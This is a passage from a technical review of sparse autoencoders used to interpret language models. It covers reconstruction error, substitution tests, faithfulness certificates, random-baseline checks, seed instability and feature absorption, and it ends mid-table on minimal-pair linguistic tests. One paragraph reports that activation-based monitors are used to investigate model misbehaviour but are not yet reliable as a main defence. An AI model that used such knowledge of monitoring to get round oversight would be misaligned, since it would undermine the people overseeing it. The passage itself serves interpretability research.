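In GPT-2, $w_1$ is 97% and the SAE explains 99.6% of the variance. The formula therefore gives 0.4% ÷ 3%, or about 13%, as the share of variance outside the dominant direction that the SAE misses, close to the 14% to 15% that Delisle and Tan measured. Their SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. These SAEs were small and trained on only 5 million tokens, so a larger one may well miss less, but the reported score would still hide the loss.

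The size of the distortion varies between released dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, a suite for Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction is typically 2.1 times the overall share, so a reported explained variance of 90% would mean about 79% outside that direction. The ratio is only 1.02 to 1.05 for Llama Scope and the original Gemma Scope. For Qwen Scope, a 2026 release, the ratio is about 99 on all tokens but falls to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan exclude the roughly 0.8% of tokens with the most extreme activations. Comparing explained variance across suites therefore requires knowing which tokens each score covers.

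The problem is probably small for Jiang and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, a relative of their reader model, leaving out the first position cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. They could also leave that token out when pooling. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were used to reconstruct the dominant direction, leaving almost none to describe the text. Max-pooling would copy those latents into nearly every document's embedding, where they would not help tell documents apart.

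### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

The substitution test measures how well reconstructions preserve the model's behaviour. Researchers replace the activations at the SAE's layer with their reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and record how much the prediction loss rises. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Some also measure the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and the new ones, which reflects changes in the probabilities of all tokens.

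Many papers convert the rise in loss into a percentage called "loss recovered". *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with all zeros. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.3 and the loss with zeros is 12.0. The SAE has recovered (12.0 − 2.3) ÷ (12.0 − 2.0) = 97% of the loss. But a loss of 12.0 is about what a model would get by guessing uniformly among the 128,000 or so tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Compared with a model that badly broken, almost anything looks good, and a far smaller language model with a loss of 2.3 would also score 97%. Meanwhile, the typical probability on the correct next token has fallen by about a quarter (e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74).

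*SharedSAE* uses the mean activation as its baseline, which gives lower scores. If the loss with the mean were 7.0, the same SAE would score 94%.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed a more informative comparison, based on how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss. When they put the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the zero baseline. Bushnaq estimated that year that inserting one of the best available SAEs usually reduced a model's effective training compute by at least 90%, and sometimes by 99%. Gao agreed in a reply that the zero baseline "gives misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda also agreed with the general point, but said that the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find, and that he typically reports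 the rise in loss itself.

Evaluations of SAEs now commonly report the rise in the language model's loss alongside the unexplained variance. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with SAEs for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and dictionaries of up to about a million latents. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), reports both measures. Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token gave closer reconstructions but had little effect on how well a language model could explain the latents. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, on a 2026 suite for two Qwen3 models, treats explained variance as the secondary measure because it ignores how errors affect later layers.

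McDougall and colleagues' results show why both measures are necessary. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the separate outputs that each layer adds to it. All the SAEs explained roughly the same share of variance, but those trained on the residual stream raised the loss more. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, so an error there damages more than one layer's contribution. The Goodfire SAE was also trained on the residual stream.

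The rise in loss is also an imperfect measure of lost information. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested SAEs on a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found that replacing early-layer activations with their reconstructions sometimes lowered the loss. Evidently, an SAE can remove something from an activation and improve the model's predictions.

### What the error contains

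Much of the reconstruction error is systematic, so a researcher analysing text cannot dismiss it as random noise. In *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders*, Josh Engels and colleagues used a linear map from the original activation to predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. The tokens that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did, so some contexts seem to be hard for SAEs of any size.

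The part of the error that a linear map could not predict contained fewer features that the SAE had yet to learn than the predictable part did, and new SAEs trained on it did worse. This suggests that missing properties are more likely to be found in the predictable part, and that some of the unpredictable part may be a by-product of the SAE itself. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

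Wes Gurnee compared SAE errors with random ones in a 2024 post, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. For each activation in GPT-2 Small, he measured the distance to its reconstruction, then moved the activation the same distance in a random direction. The SAE's error changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random error, so SAEs seemed to be damaging exactly the directions the model relies on.

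Random directions are an easy comparison, however, because most directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions look nothing like the differences between real activations. Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the test later in 2024 with random errors that followed the statistics of real activations, and the SAE errors no longer stood out. SAE errors probably do about as much damage as any other error made of realistic activation patterns. This still suggests that SAEs discard more than noise, since realistic patterns are the ones likely to carry information about the text.

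The part of the activations that SAEs miss is large enough to include information about grammar, tone or style. A yes-or-no property such as tense can take up a single direction, and Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs missed 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. If that variance were spread evenly over the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B, 12% of it would amount to about 980 directions. The variance in real activations is less evenly spread, and since the training objective favours strong and common features, the losses should fall mostly on weak or rare ones. A property that the model represents only weakly could be lost even if it is present in every sentence.

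Experiments with "whitening" support this worry. Whitening rescales activations so that every direction has about the same variance, which prevents an SAE from lowering its error by reconstructing mainly the strong ones. Delisle and Tan report a 2025 finding by Saraswatula and Klindt that whitening made properties easier for simple probes to read from a few latents, even though it made the reconstructions worse. Delisle and Tan's own whitened SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B cut the error outside the dominant direction by 39%, but its total error more than doubled, so it would do badly on the usual score.

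In another of their experiments, however, reducing the reconstruction error made little difference to probe accuracy. They removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, which cut the remaining error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They then trained probes on 20 latents from each version of the SAE to identify the sentiment of film and product reviews, the topic of news stories and the emotion of short messages. Average accuracy across these four tasks changed by less than one percentage point. Topic, sentiment and emotion are probably among the easier properties to capture, so the result is weaker evidence about grammar.

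Delisle and Tan tested one grammatical property, whether a subject is singular or plural. They changed five latents at a time and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are" but kept the same verb when only some other noun had changed. On Gemma-2-2B this worked in 64% to 65% of cases. On GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B it never worked with the usual way of choosing latents. When they excluded latents aligned with the dominant direction, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. At least on Gemma, a few latents carry enough information about number to control the verb. The low rates on the other models could mean that the SAEs lost this information or spread it over more than five latents.

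### A certificate for faithfulness

Substitution results describe the texts that researchers happened to test. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived a bound that extends to new texts of the same kind. They ask whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's predictive behaviour to put a useful upper limit on the loss of the original model. The limit has three parts:

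$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta$$

$R(M)$ is the expected loss of the original model on new text. $R(h)$ is the expected loss when the model runs on reconstructions that use only latents seen in an earlier calibration sample. $\epsilon$ is the average absolute change in loss caused by substituting the full reconstruction, and $\eta$ is the probability that reconstructing a new text requires a latent not seen in the calibration sample. The effect on loss in that case is unknown, so the bound uses the largest possible difference in loss, $\Delta$.

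For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three measured parts of the bound are 6.206, 0.915 and 0.049 bits, which add up to 7.17. Adding 0.75 bits to account for testing only 10,000 text samples gives an upper limit of 7.92 bits on the original model's loss on new text, with 95% confidence. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a bound as informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

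This is a very low bar. The original model's measured loss is about 5.3 bits, and measuring it directly gives a tighter limit than going through the SAE, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge. Their purpose is to find out whether the SAE route works at all and where it fails. The results by layer are more informative than the pass mark:

| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Loss with reconstruction (bits) | Same top prediction as the original | Bound with unlimited test data (bits) | Below uniform guessing? |
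|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 0.8% | 26.29 | No |
| 12 | 12.13 | 14.7% | 19.32 | No |
| 16 | 10.72 | 18.1% | 17.05 | No |
| 20 | 8.73 | 36.2% | 12.52 | Yes |
| 24 | 7.90 | 46.6% | 10.72 | Yes |
| 30 | 6.21 | 67.0% | 7.17 | Yes |

Layer 20 can receive a certificate even though the altered model agrees with the original's top prediction only about a third of the time. Early layers do badly because their reconstructions are worse and later layers amplify the errors. The differences between layers were much smaller in GPT-2 Small, so this pattern may be specific to Llama or its SAEs.

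To compare models at equal sparsity, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 latents per token in every SAE, although the Llama SAEs were trained with 192. Doubling the number to 128 cut the samples needed for a certificate at layer 30 from about 5,000 to about 1,000. The near-total failures in the early layers may therefore be partly due to running the SAEs with a third of their usual latents. The Goodfire SAE is at layer 50 of 80, the same relative depth as layer 20 here, but it averages 121 latents per token on a different model, so the 36% figure is a poor guide to how well it would do.

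The guarantee also requires that the model, the SAE and the set of calibration latents be fixed before testing, and that the test samples be independent draws from the same source as the new text. The loss must have a maximum, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ensured by mixing the model's predictions in equal parts with a uniform distribution. They tested GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on 32-token passages of English web text. The certificates stayed informative when 15% of the tokens were replaced at random, but not when every token was random. Someone analysing 2,000-token chat transcripts would have to calibrate and test again on transcripts.

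Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also ran the altered models on three benchmarks, which give more detail about what kind of information is lost. The model must choose which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence (WinoGrande), which of two methods would achieve a physical goal (PIQA), or which of four endings best continues a passage (HellaSwag). With reconstructions at layer 30, Llama's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.9% on WinoGrande, from 80.4% to 76.2% on PIQA and from 63.4% to 58.2% on HellaSwag.

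The drops in accuracy are similar in raw terms but differ relative to guessing, which would score 50%, 50% and 25%. The altered model lost 42% of its advantage over guessing on WinoGrande and about 14% on each of the others. By this measure, the loss was also largest on WinoGrande at layers 16 to 28 and in Gemma-2B. WinoGrande's questions come in near-identical pairs in which changing a word or two changes the right noun, so the model has to keep track of which noun goes with which description. The larger loss fits the earlier concern that SAEs struggle with who did what to whom, but it is weak evidence because any kind of damage would probably lower scores most on a test that depends on fine distinctions.

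Choosing a layer for its high substitution score can even mean choosing the wrong one for analysing text. In one example, the prompt was a logic puzzle about a violinist, and the next word was "silent". At layer 24, the strongest latents included one associated with "silent", "silence" and "quiet", and the altered model predicted the word correctly. Such a latent may represent the word the model is about to produce, whereas someone analysing documents wants latents that describe the existing text, such as the fact that it is a deduction. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that their certificates concern only predictions and do not show that any latent is interpretable. High explained variance also does not show that an SAE has found a model's true features.

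### Anthropic's change of priorities

Reconstruction error matters most to researchers who want to explain a network completely, since they still have to explain whatever the error contains. Complete explanation was long the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which trained the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, reports that the team's priorities changed substantially over the previous year. The team now puts more of its effort into research that could help AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into describing what models do at different levels of abstraction.

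Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team also has more urgent work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less, and investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was representing internally when it acted. Translating internal activity into ordinary text has been more successful than seeking a complete explanation. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this approach, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

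Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues, describes how the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress.

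## Tests with known answers, random baselines and repeated training

Close reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE's latents are units the language model itself uses. Nobody has a list of a real model's units, so researchers have planted known features in artificial activations, compared trained SAEs with partly random ones, and trained the same SAE repeatedly to see whether it learns the same latents. The results mostly count against the idea that latents are the model's own units. They are less of a problem for Jiang and colleagues, who only need latents that reliably indicate a text's properties.

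### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction. Each activation was the sum of about 20 features at varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on these activations: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns a firing threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones). Every SAE had the ideal settings of 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. To see which features an SAE had recovered, they measured the cosine similarity between each feature and its closest latent, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

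When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

Real features vary widely in frequency, so in a second version the most common features appeared up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four designs then explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

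These percentages exaggerate how much of a text's content an SAE would miss. In this test, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE that finds only common features can therefore capture much of what is in a text while missing nearly all the rare properties.

The artificial activations may also be more crowded than real ones. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the noise on each feature is about 0.44 times the signal, compared with 0.12 in the earlier calculation for Llama 3.3 70B. But TopK's near-perfect score shows that the equally common features could be recovered, even though the other designs failed to do so. The other designs also did badly on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose planted features are correlated, as real ones probably are. With 20 active latents, BatchTopK explained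 80% of the variance there, but the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was only 0.32, compared with 0.64 for TopK. This is a little worrying for Jiang and colleagues, who believe their SAE uses BatchTopK.

### Partly random autoencoders

On real activations, where the features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues tested how much an SAE's scores depend on what it has learned. If high scores indicate meaningful latents, an SAE with random parts should score much lower. They made three frozen baselines, each keeping one component at or near its random starting values while the rest trains normally.

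| Baseline | What stays random | What it can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction each latent adds to the reconstruction | When each latent fires, and how strongly |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The same directions, which must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values | When each latent fires, and small changes of direction |
| Frozen encoder | The direction each latent looks for in an activation | The threshold for firing, and the direction each latent adds |

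Korznikov and colleagues based the soft-frozen decoder on an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. This led them to suspect that SAEs get most of their reconstruction quality from small adjustments to random directions.

A similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction still leaves room for learning. A direction of length 1 can consist of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it, so a soft-frozen latent can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The paper correctly calculates that the chance of some latent being able to match an arbitrary feature exactly is below 1 in 10^315,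 but this does not rule out a substantial partial match.

The main tests used the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
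| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probing columns give the accuracy of probes that use only the one or five latents most closely related to a property, such as a text's language. Guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers tried to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. They did this by swapping in latent strengths from another city.

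They also tested interpretability by having GPT-4o-mini write a label for each of 200 latents and having another copy use the label to predict which of 100 passages activated the latent. The predictions' accuracy averaged 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.87 for the best baseline. Some soft-frozen latents had quite abstract labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

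Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline does well on all of them. The soft-frozen decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on reconstruction but is clearly worse at probing. The frozen decoder is better at probing but reconstructs poorly. Across three training runs of each SAE, on two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

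Some differences that look small in the averages are also important. With five latents, the probe on the trained SAE was wrong on 15% of examples, compared with 20% for the probe on the best baseline. At a later layer of Gemma, the error rates were 10% and 17%.

The ties between the baselines and the trained SAEs on causal editing are less informative than they look, because some of the trained SAEs barely beat doing nothing. The score averages whether the edit changed the target fact and whether it left other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The trained BatchTopK SAEs scored only 0.51 at the later Gemma layer and 0.53 in Llama.

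The warning about the tests is still justified. A frozen encoder's directions are random and stay fixed during training, yet one of its latents can identify a text's language, topic or sentiment better than chance. This is because such properties change an activation a lot, and some of the 73,728 random directions will point partly along the change. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's units. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

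*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply, and it broadly supports them. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard test suite that supplied the probing and editing tests, by checking how much each score varies when the test is rerun on the same SAE, whether it tracks the ground truth on synthetic SAEs, and whether it separates earlier from later stages of training. Two of the suite's other metrics failed badly enough that Chanin advises against using them. The rest were noisier and distinguished SAEs less well than researchers had assumed. Some of the failure to separate trained SAEs from frozen ones may therefore come from insensitive tests, though this doesn't make a high score any more reassuring.

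### Autoencoders for random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers and trained TopK SAEs on the activations. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in new passages were the ones that activated the latent.

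For the largest model, labels from the random versions worked about as well as labels from the trained one. Labels performed near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

The control suggests that the SAEs were detecting individual words. In a random model, every occurrence of "dog" normally starts from the same vector, and the random layers preserve much of that vector. An SAE can therefore have a latent for "dog" with an accurate label, although the model has learned nothing about dogs or language. Single-word latents are also the easiest kind to label. According to one commenter in the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers think the results are valid but partly due to the labelling method.

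Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the trained models, this variety increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it was mostly lower and did not increase in the same way. Latents from a random model can therefore detect specific words, but there is no sign that they capture properties that many different words can express, such as politeness. These properties matter most for the claim that latents capture more than topic.

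### Training the same autoencoder again

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If latents were the model's own units, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

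SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their latents when they had about 33,000 latents and were trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% when they had about 131,000 and were trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs.

Many of the unmatched latents were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE fired on short fragments inside longer words. Someone searching for Supreme Court citations could find a suitable latent in the first SAE and none in the second.

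Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more encouraging results with 96 SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They used a looser test that compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the others), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

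In GPT-2, the stable latents tended to be more abstract. Their labels more often described phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meanings, while the labels of unstable latents more often described capital letters, punctuation and parts of words. The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of the labels for stable latents and 4% of those for unstable ones, while "substring" appeared in 11% and 39%. Given only a latent's label, GPT-5 was 88% accurate at predicting whether the latent was stable.

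The directions of unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space, so these latents aren't simply noise. The researchers reproduced this in a small simulation with 20 features in a shared two-dimensional plane. Different SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' explanation that an SAE can divide up a curved concept in several equally good ways.

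Repeated training revealed a problem that label scores had missed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the labels could still score highly, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. This is some evidence that the stable latents of a trained model reflect something the model has learned, but it does not show that the model uses them individually. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of a vision model, recommends checking whether matched latents also have the same effect on the output, because latents with similar directions may not.

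The share of unstable latents depends heavily on the training recipe. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, about 10% of latents were unstable under both TopK and BatchTopK, compared with under 1% for ReLU SAEs, which reconstructed activations less well. So it would help to know which recipe Goodfire used. Longer training lowered the unstable share, but it had levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

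Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study from October 2026, varied the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | Latents matching the reference, BatchTopK | Latents matching the reference, ReLU |
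|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even these figures may be too high. Of the three matched pairs the paper gives as examples, two have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random values. They probably started from the same values, and SAEs with independent starting values would probably match less often.

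The scores on standard tests changed much less. With 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAEs recovered almost as much of the model's loss as the reference ones, with an average gap of 0.007. They scored 0.02 higher on probing with a single latent, though this could easily be chance. So two dictionaries that share only 2% of their latents, by this strict standard, can indicate certain properties of a text about equally well. This is the clearest evidence that latents can be readable without being the model's own units.

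### Latents that split and combine

Dictionary size also changes which latents an SAE finds. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken down further). They tested completeness by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Adding a latent should improve the reconstruction if it carries information the smaller SAE lacks, but makes it worse if the smaller SAE already has a similar latent, because the same information is then counted twice.

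They found both kinds. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3, and the smaller SAE's reconstruction was noticeably worse on text containing the phrase.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" broke a latent for Albert Einstein down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of such components, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

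Latents combine because SAEs are trained to keep few of them active. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. A "blue square" latent lowers the sparsity penalty even though it adds no information to the "blue" and "square" latents.

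The nine-latent version is inconvenient but usable for someone reading text. A search for everything blue must include three latents instead of one, or more if the dictionary also combines blue with sizes and materials. Similarly, a large dictionary might have separate latents for sarcasm about politics, sport and technology, and a person who found only the politics latent would seriously underestimate how much sarcasm there was. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

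### Feature absorption

A latent can also seem to cover a property but miss some of its most obvious examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. It happens when one feature implies another, as being the word "short" implies starting with S.

Suppose that "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" has the direction (0, 1). The activation on "short" is then (1, 1). For simplicity, give another S-word, "sun", the activation (1, 0). Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly:

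| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of latent 2 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Strengths on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Total strength on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

The version with absorption has a lower L1 penalty because it uses one latent on "short" instead of two, so training favours it. The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If latent 1 has the encoder direction (1, −1), its dot product is 1 with "sun" and 0 with "short". Someone who saw many S-words among the examples that activate latent 1 could reasonably label it "starts with S", but it would never fire on "short".

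Chanin and colleagues found this in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure that counts both misses and false alarms) of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead. The direction of latent 1085 pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the property. When the researchers removed that part of its direction, latent 1085 no longer had much effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

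They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not solve it. Sparser SAEs tended to have first-letter latents with few false alarms but many misses, and denser SAEs had the opposite problem. More training data may make absorption worse. In Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs for Gemma, the absorption score was about 0.1 worse with 500 million tokens than with 5 million.

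The same thing could happen with grammar or style. In an SAE trained on chat, "how do I" might be common enough to get its own latent, which could then fire in place of a general question latent. A collection of "how do I" questions would then seem to contain fewer questions than a collection of "why" questions. Max-pooling helps with long documents because the general latent has to fire only once, and another question will often trigger it. It does not help with a short message that asks a single question.

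### Which problems matter for reading text

Jiang and colleagues' method uses only the encoder and ignores the directions that latents add to the reconstruction, so the frozen-decoder results are much weaker evidence against it. Both decoder baselines learn when their latents fire in the normal way. Their good scores therefore show that latents can be useful signs of a text's properties even when their output directions are mostly random. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to find the model's own directions, but it doesn't make the latents less reliable as signs of those properties.

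The frozen encoder is the relevant comparison for text analysis because its latents fire according to random directions. Training the encoder makes latents easier to interpret. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

The labelling test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares passages that activate a latent with random passages that do not. If a latent fires on passive sentences about football, the label "football" would probably score well, since few random passages are about football. The test is therefore weak evidence that a label identifies the right property of a text when topic and grammar occur together.

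The probing tests have a similar gap. They cover professions, the product category and sentiment of reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Apart from sentiment, these are mostly about subject matter or vocabulary. Trained and frozen SAEs could score similarly on these tests and still differ greatly in how well they capture grammar or the structure of an argument.

Probing also gives random latents an advantage that they wouldn't have in practice, because the researchers use labelled examples to pick the latent that best separates, say, French from other languages. A random latent may fire somewhat more often on French and also on recipes, legal notices and computer code. A probe can use that difference, but nobody would label the latent "French", so a person searching the labels would never find it. High probing scores for frozen baselines are therefore weaker evidence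 that their latents are readable than the label scores are.

Absorption and seed dependence matter more for text analysis. Absorption causes a latent to systematically miss some cases that its label covers. Because of seed dependence, chance partly determines which rarer properties get a latent. If no label matches a property, the texts may still have it, and another SAE trained on the same activations might have a latent for it.

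One remedy is to use several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary of the usual size from the most stable ones. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. This method should work well for studying common properties of text, but it could discard a latent for a rare property if that latent appeared in only one run. For rare properties, it may be better to keep the separate dictionaries and search them all.

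## Controlled experiments on grammar, pragmatics and concepts

Most of the probing tests in the previous section were about subject matter or vocabulary. To find out whether a latent responds to grammar or tone, researchers need texts that share a topic but differ in the property being tested, such as minimal pairs. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by the dog" describe the same event, so a latent that fires only on the second cannot simply be a latent for cats, dogs or chasing.

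### 145 phenomena in minimal pairs

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese, with 50 minimal pairs for each. They cover morphology (word forms, such as the past tense), syntax (sentence structure), semantics (meaning, such as cause and effect) and pragmatics (language use in context, such as politeness). People wrote the first five pairs for each phenomenon, language models expanded the set, and volunteers edited and reviewed the results. The researchers ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the latents of an SAE at each of the model's 32 layers.

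They score a latent with two probabilities. A latent counts as "on" for a sentence if its strength reaches a threshold, which is its median strength over the whole corpus. The probability of sufficiency (PS) asks how often adding the phenomenon turns the latent on, and the probability of necessity (PN) asks how often removing the phenomenon turns it off:

$$\text{PS} = P(\text{on with} \mid \text{off without}), \qquad \text{PN} = P(\text{off without} \mid \text{on with})$$

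The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2·PS·PN/(PS + PN), which is low if either probability is low. Suppose a latent behaves as follows on 50 passive sentences and their active versions:

| | Off on the active version | On for the active version |
|---|---|---|
| **On for the passive version** | 36 pairs | 4 pairs |
| **Off on the passive version** | 9 pairs | 1 pair |

The latent is off for the active version in 45 pairs and turns on for the passive version in 36 of them, so PS is 36/45 = 0.80. It is on for the passive version in 40 pairs and off for the active version in 36 of them, so PN is 36/40 = 0.90. The harmonic mean of PS and PN is 0.85.

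The pair in the bottom right corner, where the latent fires only on the wrong sentence, affects neither number. A latent that fired only on the passive version in 25 pairs and only on the active version in the other 25 would therefore get a perfect 1.00, although its firing would not indicate whether a sentence is passive. As safeguards, Jing and colleagues first discard the three-quarters of latents whose average strength differs least between the two versions, and later have GPT-4o inspect the ten best-scoring latents and reject any that do not fit. The first step may remove little more than silent latents, since most latents in a large dictionary never fire on 100 short sentences.

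These are the average scores for the latents that GPT-4o accepted:

| Level | English PS | English PN | English overall | Chinese overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
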